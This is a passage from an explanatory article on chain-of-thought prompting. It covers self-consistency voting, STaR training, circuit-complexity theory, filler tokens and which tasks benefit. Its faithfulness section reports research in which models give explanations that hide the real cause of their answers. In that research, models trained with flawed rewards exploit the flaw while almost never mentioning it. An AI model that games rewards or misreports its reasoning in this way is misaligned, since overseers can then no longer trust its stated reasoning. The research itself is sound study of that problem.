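| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight exemplars with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

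Adding one sentence to the prompt helped far more than adding eight solved problems that showed no working, so the sentence must have elicited an ability the model already had. Exemplars that included reasoning helped even more, but only when they suited the task. With exemplars from the multiple-choice dataset CommonsenseQA, the model scored just 27.0% on MultiArith.

Kojima and colleagues tested 16 prompts on MultiArith. Starting the answer with "First," gave 77.3%, almost as good as the best prompt. "Let's think" gave 57.5%, and adding "step by step" raised the score by 21 points. Prompts that did not encourage reasoning left the score near the 17.7% baseline, including "Don't think. Just feel." (18.8%) and "Abrakadabra!" (15.5%).

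Some of the gains on other tasks are misleading because of answer extraction. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions where guessing would score about 50%, almost all of the apparent gain came from the phrase that ended the direct prompt. Accuracy was 12.7% with direct prompting and 54.8% with zero-shot CoT, but direct prompting scored 54.3% when the researchers replaced its task-specific phrase with a plain "The answer is". The same change raised the direct score on GSM8K only from 10.4% to 12.5%, so the wording doesn't explain the gain on math problems. On CommonsenseQA, zero-shot CoT lowered accuracy with either phrase.

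### Self-consistency

The first CoT experiments used greedy decoding, so each question got a single chain, and one bad step could lead to a wrong answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains for each question with some randomness and took the most common final answer, a method they call self-consistency.

In one of their examples, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between them. PaLM's greedy chain ignored the last 15 miles and answered 60 − 20 = 40. One sampled chain calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and calculated 45 − 20 = 25. Correct chains reach the same answer even when their steps differ, so they tend to agree more often than incorrect chains do.

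On GSM8K, voting over sampled chains raised PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%, and with zero-shot CoT it raised PaLM from 43.0% to 69.2%. Varying the prompt helped much less than varying the reasoning. With LaMDA, one greedy chain scored 17.1%, a vote over 40 different exemplar orders scored 19.2%, and a vote over 40 sampled chains scored 27.7%.

The statistics are easiest to follow for a question with two possible answers. Suppose that each chain is right 60% of the time and that errors are independent. With three chains, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of 64.8%. For an odd number of chains n, the general formula is

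P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k chains are right.

| Chains | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% | 90.3% |

Real chains do much worse than this, because they all come from the same weights and the same prompt. If a question's wording misleads the model in one chain, it will probably do so in others. Suppose each chain is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A vote among 41 chains gets almost all of the first half right and almost all of the second half wrong, so voting lowers accuracy from 60% to about 50%.

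Sampled chains of thought are far from independent on StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. PaLM answered 75.3% of the questions correctly with one greedy chain and 81.6% with a majority vote over 40 sampled chains. If each sampled chain had an independent 70% chance of being right on every question, the vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, since the right answer needs only to be more common than any single wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting can succeed even if only 30% of chains are right, as long as the wrong answers are scattered. The guide's claim that accuracy always improves with more chains cannot be true in general, because when the most common answer is wrong, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

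Generating 40 chains takes about 40 times as much computation as generating one, so Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10, which usually gives most of the benefit. On GSM8K, an answer was more likely to be right when more of the chains agreed on it, so a split vote is a reason to check the answer.

### From prompts to training data

Correct reasoning produced by prompting can also serve as training data. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few exemplars with reasoning and had it answer thousands of training questions. They fine-tuned the model on the chains that reached the right answer, then used the improved model to produce the next batch. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning to match, and removed the hint before training.

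On CommonsenseQA, this method reached 72.5%, which was 12.5 points better than fine-tuning GPT-J to answer directly and about equal to a fine-tuned model 30 times larger than GPT-J. On addition, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right when given only exemplars, even ones with reasoning. After 16 rounds of training, it got 89.5% right on sums of numbers with up to five digits.

The filter checks only the final answer, so the chain about the penguins would have passed. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) used no answer key. It took the majority answer from self-consistency as correct and fine-tuned the model on every chain that reached that answer, which presumably also teaches the model some of the errors those chains share. Developers soon added written reasoning to general instruction tuning as well. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang,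 2022) describes how Google fine-tuned PaLM on about 1,800 tasks and found that the model needed chains of thought in the data to keep its reasoning ability.

Zelikman and colleagues noted that their loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. DeepSeek later used reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeek-R1* cites CoT prompting as a starting point while criticizing its dependence on human-written reasoning. Self-consistency voting still helped the resulting model, R1-Zero, raising its score on the school mathematics competition from 77.9% to 86.7%. DeepSeek found that few-shot prompts consistently lowered the performance of R1-Zero's successor, R1, and advises users to state the problem and the desired output format without examples.

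## Why writing out steps changes the answer

Written steps could improve an answer in several ways. They might let a model carry out a longer calculation than it can complete before producing a single token. They might connect facts that rarely appeared together in its training text. The extra tokens might also help regardless of what they contain. There is evidence for each explanation, and more than one can be true. A model's steps can also improve its answer without accurately reporting what led to it, or the reverse.

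### More serial computation

A transformer passes every token through the same fixed number of layers. It processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so a longer prompt doesn't give it more layers to work with. If it answers directly, it has to fit a calculation into those layers even when each step depends on the one before. If it writes down an intermediate result, like the 12 in the question about Ana's pens, the next pass can use that result from the first layer.

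The coin puzzle from the 2022 experiments shows how little a model may need to write. Let sₜ be the state of the coin after person t, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and let aₜ be 1 if that person flips the coin and 0 if they leave it alone. The coin starts heads up, so s₀ = 0, and after that

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + aₜ (mod 2),

where "mod 2" means that 1 + 1 gives 0.

| Person | Action | What the model writes |
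|---|---|---|
| 1 | flips | tails |
| 2 | leaves it | tails |
| 3 | flips | heads |
| 4 | flips | tails |

Each row depends only on the row above and one action, so the model has to carry forward a single bit, heads or tails, however many people there are.

The order of the flips doesn't matter in this puzzle, however, so a model can count them all at once and check whether the total is odd. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a one-layer transformer can learn to do this without writing any steps.

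Tracking cups as they are swapped is harder to shortcut, because the order of the swaps matters and counting them isn't enough. If cups A, B, C are in a row, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A, but doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B. With five cups, most theorists believe that no method with a fixed number of sequential steps can work out the final arrangement for arbitrarily long lists of swaps, unless it uses an enormous number of parts. A model that writes the arrangement after every swap needs to apply only one swap at a time.

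To make this precise, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at every input length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the length. These circuits can use majority gates, which check whether more than half of their inputs are 1. In NC¹, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate takes at most two inputs. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. The five-cup problem is in NC¹, and it is in TC⁰ only if the two classes are the same.

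In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this to arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. To keep the numbers small, they used arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, as hours wrap around on a clock. They proved that if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can give the answers directly for problems of every length. A transformer of fixed size can if it writes out the steps, performing one operation at a time and copying out the rest. Five layers are then enough for the expressions and four for the equations. The researchers attribute the difference to "effective depth". The output is fed back in as input, so the depth of the whole calculation grows with the length of the chain.

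Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a given number of steps adds for an input of n tokens:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with memory that grows like log n |
| About n | Every task that requires remembering one of a fixed number of states, such as the coin and cup puzzles |
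| Any power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A very short chain therefore adds little. The results about what steps make possible require some idealised components, such as attention heads that give equal weight to the tokens they select and none to the others. The upper limits hold without these idealisations. Both papers also let the precision of the model's numbers grow slowly with the input's length.

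Li and colleagues fixed the precision instead, which is closer to real hardware. Without steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class that lacks majority gates and is known to be smaller than TC⁰. With T steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, in effect by writing down the output of one gate at a time. The coin puzzle lies outside AC⁰, so this model of a transformer needs written steps to solve it once the list is long enough. Yet one layer learned the puzzle in practice, which is a reason not to apply these theorems too literally to problems of ordinary length.

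Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls proving strong limits on TC⁰ circuits a central open problem, and *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of research problems, still listed the separation of the two classes as open on August 10, 2026. In November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication, but it doesn't settle whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Lance Fortnow writes in a blog post about the proof, *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), that it gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, the claims about what transformers can't do directly would lose their support, but the proofs of what they can do with steps would still hold.

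Experiments with small trained models agree with the theory. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on their two mathematical tasks and two standard programming problems. Models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, while models trained on full solutions learned all four tasks and also handled inputs longer than those in training. Li and colleagues trained models to combine permutations (the cup problem) and to do two other tasks that appear to be serial. A few layers were enough when the models wrote out steps, but without steps they needed many layers or failed altogether.

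All of this concerns what a model could do with the right weights. It doesn't guarantee that training will find those weights or that a prompt will make the model use them. It also doesn't explain by itself why GPT-3 failed at school word problems, since those take two to eight steps and GPT-3 has 96 layers. A plausible guess is that pretraining had not taught GPT-3 to do several calculations in sequence within its layers, but had included plenty of text in which people wrote one calculation after another.

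Steps also bring their own errors. Suppose a model tracking the coin gets each update wrong with probability e, independently. Two errors cancel, so the chance that the final state is right after n people is

(1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2.

With an error rate of 1% and 50 people, this is only 68%. A long chain makes a calculation possible without making it reliable.

### Connecting facts that training kept apart

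Network depth can't be the whole explanation, because writing out steps also helps with questions that require very little calculation. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) propose in *Why think step by step?* that the benefit comes from the structure of training text. Documents tend to discuss closely related things together, so a model may have good estimates of how A relates to B and B to C, but have seen almost nothing that mentions A and C together.

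Suppose that travel guides mention whether a town is on the coast and whether its winters are mild, while gardening books mention mild winters and lemon trees. No text mentions both the coast and lemons. Suppose also that:

- half of all towns are on the coast
- 90% of coastal towns have mild winters, and 10% of inland towns do
- lemons grow in 90% of towns with mild winters, and in 10% of the others

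If lemons depend on the coast only through the winters, the chance that lemons grow in a coastal town is

p(lemons | coast) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

A model that has never seen the two together has no direct evidence about this. Its safest guess from training is the overall share of towns with lemons, which is 50%. If the model first writes whether the winters are mild, it needs only the two relationships it has learned. It will write "mild" 90% of the time, and after "mild" it will write "lemons" 90% of the time. Over many chains, it will answer "lemons" 82% of the time.

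Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for a chain of variables where the training data contains only neighbouring pairs. A model that predicts one variable directly from a distant one gives that variable's overall average, and generating the variables in between first gives an estimate closer to the truth. They then trained small transformers on data from artificial networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training sample included only variables close to one another in the network, and the researchers held back some pairs of related variables for testing.

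Generating intermediate variables improved the estimates for the held-out pairs, including when the model chose the variables itself. The benefit disappeared when the researchers grouped the variables in the samples according to a different network instead of their real connections. Training on local samples and reasoning between them also took much less data than training on samples that showed every variable.

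The control with the wrong groups makes this experiment convincing, because only the structure of the training data changed. It is harder to say how much of the effect in large language models comes from locality, since nobody can easily list which facts appeared together in trillions of tokens. The artificial networks also had well-defined routes between variables, whereas in ordinary language a model may take a poor route. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) cites experiments in which models had trouble exploring several lines of reasoning and tended to follow their existing biases.

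Locality and serial depth lead to different predictions about when writing out steps helps. The lemon question has only one intermediate fact, so serial depth is no obstacle. Tracking the cups requires many updates in a row, but no rare combination of facts. Word problems probably involve some of both.

### Filler tokens and invalid steps

Both accounts assume that the content of the steps matters. Wei and colleagues' experiment supports that assumption, since the row of dots did not help LaMDA, but LaMDA had not been trained to use dots. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a transformer of 34 million weights from scratch to use dots on problems such as 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item was a short row of digits, and the sums wrapped around at 10. On the longest lists, of 12 items, the model solved essentially every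 problem when a row of dots came before its answer, but only about two thirds without the dots.

The dots carry no intermediate results, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. A list of 12 items contains 220 possible triples, and hidden states above different dots can check different triples at the same time. The final token then combines the results. Dots therefore allow more parallel computation but add no sequential steps, and Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with filler tokens still cannot solve problems outside TC⁰. In theory, dots should help with 3SUM but not with the cup problem.

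The model had difficulty learning to use the filler dots. It succeeded when its training also included written solutions whose parts could be worked out independently. When each step in the solutions depended on earlier ones, the skill did not carry over to the dots. Ordinary text contains few solutions with independent parts, which may be why models of that period did not benefit from filler.

Newer models do benefit a little from added text that contains no reasoning. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics and made it answer without written reasoning. Putting a meaningless count ("1 2 3 …") before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem had a similar effect. The gain is small compared with what written steps can add, but it means that a model may do extra computation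 even when it writes out no reasoning.

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Boshi Wang, Sewon Min and colleagues (2023) tested exemplars with incorrect reasoning. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. Invalid exemplars kept over 80% to 90% of the performance of valid ones. Making the reasoning irrelevant to the question, or putting its steps in the wrong order, reduced performance much more.

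The broken reasoning was in the exemplars, and the model's own chains remained mostly coherent, so the result does not show that logic is unimportant. The exemplars apparently showed the model what kind of text to write, as the randomly labelled ones did in Min and colleagues' earlier experiment, and the ability to reason correctly came from its weights. Li and colleagues take the result as a sign that the form of chain-of-thought prompting matters at least as much as its content. That seems right for the exemplars, but not for the steps the model writes itself.

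Some of the work those steps involve can be detected in the model's hidden states. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label passages in the mathematical reasoning of three open models with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts or doing arithmetic. They looked for directions in the hidden states that distinguished the operations. For Qwen3-8B, this method ranked a passage that performed a given operation above one that did not about 94% of the time, compared with 85% for a classifier that used only the words. In the middle layers, a word's representation depended on which operation it was part of.

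They also reran the model on the same text while preventing the first token of a passage from using the 30 tokens before it. This weakened the signal for the operation about to begin, so the preceding steps help set up the next one. When a step contained a factual error, the signal was only slightly weaker, so a model can be "doing arithmetic" internally and still get it wrong.

These results show that the text of a chain corresponds to something in the network. They are less informative about whether the chain determines the answer, because the masking experiment measured a hidden state rather than the model's conclusion. The labels were also imperfect, since GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 64 of 84 passages.

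### Whether the steps report what moved the answer

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately represents what led the model to its answer. A chain can be unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true, and a faithful chain can contain mistakes.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known demonstration in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They reordered the options in multiple-choice exemplars with written reasoning so that the correct answer was always (A), then asked new questions whose answers were not (A). One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. With ordinary exemplars, GPT-3.5 wrote that Rooney is a soccer player and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, and answered that the sentence was plausible. With the reordered exemplars, it wrote that "eighteen"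 probably referred to a yard line in American football or to golf, and chose (A), implausible.

The position of the earlier answers had changed the model's choice, and the model had produced an argument about sport to support it. Turpin and colleagues also tested a more direct bias, where the user suggested a wrong answer. Across 13 tasks, biases of this kind lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

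The experiment identifies a cause by changing it and observing that the answer changes, so it doesn't rely on guesses about what happened inside the model. But it doesn't show whether the written reasoning affected the answer. The bias might have fixed the answer as (A) first, with the reasoning then generated to fit, or it might have distorted the reasoning, which then led to (A).

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested whether models rely on their written reasoning by altering the chain of thought. In one test they cut the chain off partway and made the model answer immediately. In another they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the model probably did not need the chain.

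The results depended heavily on the task. On AQuA's algebra problems, having a chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three of the eight tasks, including easy school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. Replacing the chain with an equally long row of dots brought no improvement. On most tasks, larger models depended less on what they had written. This could be because a larger model can answer more of the questions without help, and when it doesn't need the chain, the chain can contain anything without affecting the answer.

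More recent data suggest that on hard problems, reasoning models often have not settled on an answer even late in the chain. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut off chains after 75% of their tokens and had the model write the rest again. They did this to improve majority voting, by giving more weight to answers that reappear. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, reached its original answer again, on problems that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong:

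| Benchmark | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (school mathematics competition) | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% |

On the science problems, most wrong answers changed when only the last quarter of the chain was rewritten. If the model had chosen its answer at the start and was merely justifying it, it should have returned to that answer nearly every time. The changes suggest that the late steps were still affecting the outcome, though this evidence is indirect because Iwase and colleagues were not testing faithfulness.

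In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether reasoning models, which write so much, also disclose more about what influences their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was a user's opinion, a visual pattern marking the right option, or an answer placed in the question's metadata or in code that appeared to grade the response. When a model switched to the hinted answer with the hint present, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. They corrected the results for answers that would have changed by chance.

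| Share of chains that mentioned the hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over six types of hint | 25% | 39% |
| Message claiming unauthorised access to the answer | 41% | 19% |

Both models mentioned hints more often than comparable models without reasoning training, but still left them out most of the time. Claude's unfaithful chains were longer on average than its faithful ones (2,064 tokens versus 1,439), so the omissions were not due to a lack of length. The models mentioned hints less often on the difficult questions of GPQA than on MMLU.

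Further reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the mention rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. The researchers also trained models in six environments where a flaw let them earn reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, yet in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Models also produce unfaithful chains without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models ordinary questions in pairs, such as whether one place is farther south than another, then the same question with the places swapped. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which implies that a bias towards "yes" influenced their answers. The researchers estimated the rate of this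 behaviour at 13% for GPT-4o mini, but it was rare in the better models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

A more important limitation is that the hints were very easy to use. A model can follow "the answer is C" without any intermediate steps, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work to get the answer from a clue, its chain almost always showed that work. The theory of serial computation predicts this, because a long calculation is much harder to leave out of the text than a cause that acts within a single pass through the layers. Filler tokens slightly increase what a model can do without writing it down, which is a reason to keep checking.

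The latest measure looks inside the chain. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, first work out which earlier steps are enough to justify each later one. They then measure how strongly the model relies on those steps and how strongly on the rest. Let Aᵢ be a step, q the question, Sᵢ the earlier steps that justify Aᵢ, and Rᵢ the remaining earlier steps. Then

I(Aᵢ; Sᵢ, Rᵢ | q) = I(Aᵢ; Sᵢ | q) + I(Aᵢ; Rᵢ | q, Sᵢ),

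where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The last term is reliance that the written argument doesn't account for. Liu and colleagues add up these terms over all the steps and the final answer, and take the unexplained share as the degree of unfaithfulness. If a solution to the question about Ana's pens began "This looks easy", and that remark made the model more likely to write 7 even with 12 − 5 in front of it, the effect of the remark would count as unfaithful.

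On math problems and questions that combine several facts, the model's predictions were more uncertain when its answer relied more on factors that the written steps didn't explain. This reliance had only a weak or inconsistent link with correctness, so a right answer is poor evidence that the model followed the argument it wrote.

However, this measure would not detect the biases that Turpin and colleagues planted. Every term takes the question q as given, including any hint in it. A hint that led the model directly to its answer would leave no unexplained reliance on earlier steps, so the chain could still score well. Researchers still have to change the prompt to find out whether something in it influenced an answer.

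An answer can depend on the written steps even when those steps omit what influenced them, so tests that alter the chain and tests that plant a hint can both give correct results for the same answer. For example, the Harbour Cycles customer who wrote "I make it 75 euros" might receive this reasoning: two adults cost 30 euros a day, the last day counts as a half, and 30 × 2.5 = 75. Changing 2.5 to 3 in the chain would change the answer to 90, so the answer depends on the steps. But if the model wrote 2.5 only because she had mentioned 75, the chain omits the cause of the error. Someone could find the error by checking the chain against the price list, but would have to delete her remark and ask again to find the cause.

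## Which tasks and models still gain from chain-of-thought prompts

In experiments since 2024, asking a model to write out its steps has mostly raised scores on math problems and done little for questions that need no calculation. It has also tended to matter less for models that write out steps without being asked, as most current models do. Both results fit the idea that written steps mainly help a model carry out long calculations, although some of the early gains and losses turned out to have other causes.

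### Gains by type of task

Sprague and colleagues did the main survey of chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting in models from before reasoning models became common. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared CoT prompting with direct answering, which gave them 1,218 comparisons. On average, CoT prompting added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking a flipped coin, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without.

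Even the 0.7-point gain comes from a comparison that favors CoT, because writing out steps takes more computation than answering directly. A fair comparison would let direct answering use the same amount, for example by taking a vote among the answers to several prompts. Researchers also presumably tend to test CoT on tasks where they expect it to help.

The papers used many different models and prompts, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own experiments on 20 datasets with 14 models. Gains from CoT reached as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on the harder MATH benchmark. On most commonsense and reading comprehension datasets, CoT made little or no difference.

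"To CoT or Not to CoT?" calls a problem symbolic if it can be solved with a natural and widely accepted formal system. Working out 12 × 4 is symbolic, but a CommonsenseQA question about where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day is not. Some problems fall in between. In one set of murder mysteries, the murderer is whoever has a motive, the means and an opportunity. That rule is formal, but deciding whether a character has a motive takes common sense. CoT gave moderate gains on these mysteries.

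CoT also helps with some tasks that are not symbolic. Thirteen of the datasets tested knowledge, common sense or other informal reasoning. Across 14 models, CoT significantly improved results in 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset, even under a strict threshold adjusted for the number of tests. Of these 59 improvements, 26 were on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU Pro, which both include math questions. CoT also improved results on StrategyQA for 10 of the 14 models, but it brought no overall gain on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether writing out steps helps models connect separate facts.

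To find the source of the MMLU gain, Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. The group with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. On the rest, direct answering was almost as accurate as CoT. The equals sign is a crude but effective marker of calculation, though it is less useful for deciding in advance when to ask for steps, because it may appear only in the response.

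### Planning and execution

Solving a word problem involves setting up the calculation and then carrying it out. Sprague and colleagues called these stages planning and execution, and tested which of them benefits from written steps. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, but Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, the plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

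They compared five ways of answering:

| Method | What the model does | What produces the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Writes no steps | The model |
| Chain of thought | Writes steps in ordinary language | The model |
| Plan, then direct answer | Writes a short program or a set of logical statements | The model, immediately |
| Plan, then chain of thought | Writes the same kind of plan | The model, working through it in steps |
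| Plan, then tool | Writes the same kind of plan | A Python interpreter or a theorem prover |

On most of the math and logic datasets, the model had to work through a plan in writing, not just have one, to get most of the improvement over direct answering. This fits the theory of serial computation, because a written plan contains no intermediate results.

Giving the plan to a tool usually worked better still, even though the researchers marked a math answer wrong if the tool could not read the plan. One dataset was a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, which make calculating in text harder for a model but make no difference to a Python interpreter. The researchers conclude that CoT is a poor but universal substitute for such tools.

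In 2022, by contrast, a calculator barely helped LaMDA, because most of its errors came from choosing the wrong steps. The models of 2024 could usually set up a school word problem correctly, so more of the remaining difficulty lay in the calculation. The lesson about tools applies only where a suitable tool exists. No program can work out where to hold a cup on a river, for example, and CoT did not help much with such questions either.

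### Tasks where written steps lower accuracy

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks on which CoT does harm. They started from six kinds of task where psychologists had found that people do worse when they put their thinking into words. On three of them, models usually did worse too:

- **Artificial grammar.** The model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then had to judge whether a new string followed them. Half of the new strings had one letter changed to break the pattern.
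- **Face recognition.** The model saw a face and had to find the same person among five pictures. All five matched the same description, including hair colour and age group, so describing the face in words did not help.
- **A rule with exceptions.** The model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, getting feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. The model went through the list up to 15 times, until it got every label right in a single pass.

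The table shows the results without and then with a step-by-step prompt:

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar, accuracy | 87.5% → 64.4% | 70.7% → 62.7% | 65.9% → 67.7% |
| Face recognition, accuracy | 64.0% → 51.2% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 97.8% → 94.8% |
| Rule with exceptions, passes needed | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |

Guessing would score 50% on the grammar task, so GPT-4o lost more than half its advantage over chance with chain-of-thought prompting. The paper's most striking figure, a drop of 36.3 points, is less informative because it compares two different models. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a sample of the grammar problems, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% without step-by-step reasoning. Liu and colleagues could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they could not measure how much of the difference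 was due to reasoning.

The vehicle task best indicates what goes wrong. With CoT, GPT-4o levelled off at about eight correct labels out of ten, the score that the 80% rule produces. The earlier vehicles and their correct labels were in the prompt, but the model kept reasoning about the general rule instead of looking up the plate. When the researchers told it to match licence plates, it did as well with CoT as with direct answering. The problem was therefore the worse method that the model's steps followed by default, not the writing of steps itself.

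Results on the other three tasks were mixed. With CoT, GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictory statements rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. CoT mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features, since they could add up the features in writing. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest version, largely because it often failed to give an answer after its reasoning.

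The psychological approach still found failures better than random search. Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples from Sprague and colleagues' comparisons, and none had as large an average loss as the six tasks they had chosen. But only three of the six tasks showed consistent harm, so a task's difficulty for people is a reason to test it but doesn't reliably predict harm.

### Asking for steps that the model already writes

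The benefit of a step-by-step prompt also depends on what the model would do without it. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on GPQA Diamond's science questions, asking each question 25 times under each of three conditions. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, and another added "Think step by step." The third added neither instruction and also removed the instruction on answer format.

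Among the five non-reasoning models, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy over direct answering by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, was not statistically significant. Responses took 35% to 600% longer with the step-by-step prompt.

These gains exaggerate what a user would get by adding "Think step by step", because the baseline prompt, "Answer directly", prohibited reasoning and so lowered the scores used for comparison. Many of the models wrote out some steps without being asked, and Meincke and colleagues found that asking those models for steps had little effect.

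CoT also made some models less consistent. The researchers measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times. That share rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though CoT generally improved average accuracy. Occasional errors can lower this measure a lot, as they do worst-case scores for rewordings. If writing out steps makes a model err 2% of the time on an easy question, its average accuracy on that question falls by only two points, but its chance of answering correctly all 25 times falls to about 60%. Large gains on hard questions can therefore raise the overall average even as the model answers fewer questions correctly every time.

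The other three were reasoning models. The step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's share of perfectly answered questions fell by 13.1 points. Responses took 20% to 80% longer, typically an extra 10 to 20 seconds, with little or no gain in accuracy.

All eight models are now old, and the researchers tested them on only one benchmark. The result for reasoning models probably still holds, since later ones have had more training in when and how to reason, but the exact numbers won't apply to them.

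### Exemplars that get in the way

Researchers still often test new models with the few-shot CoT prompts of 2022. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, compared these prompts with simpler ones on GSM8K. They used three small models from 2024. Mathstral had special training in mathematics, Qwen2.5 was a general model that was also strong at reasoning, and Llama 3.1 was a general model without that emphasis. The scores, in percent, were:

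| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| The problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Exemplars from GSM8K, best result | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| The model's own solutions as exemplars, best result | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

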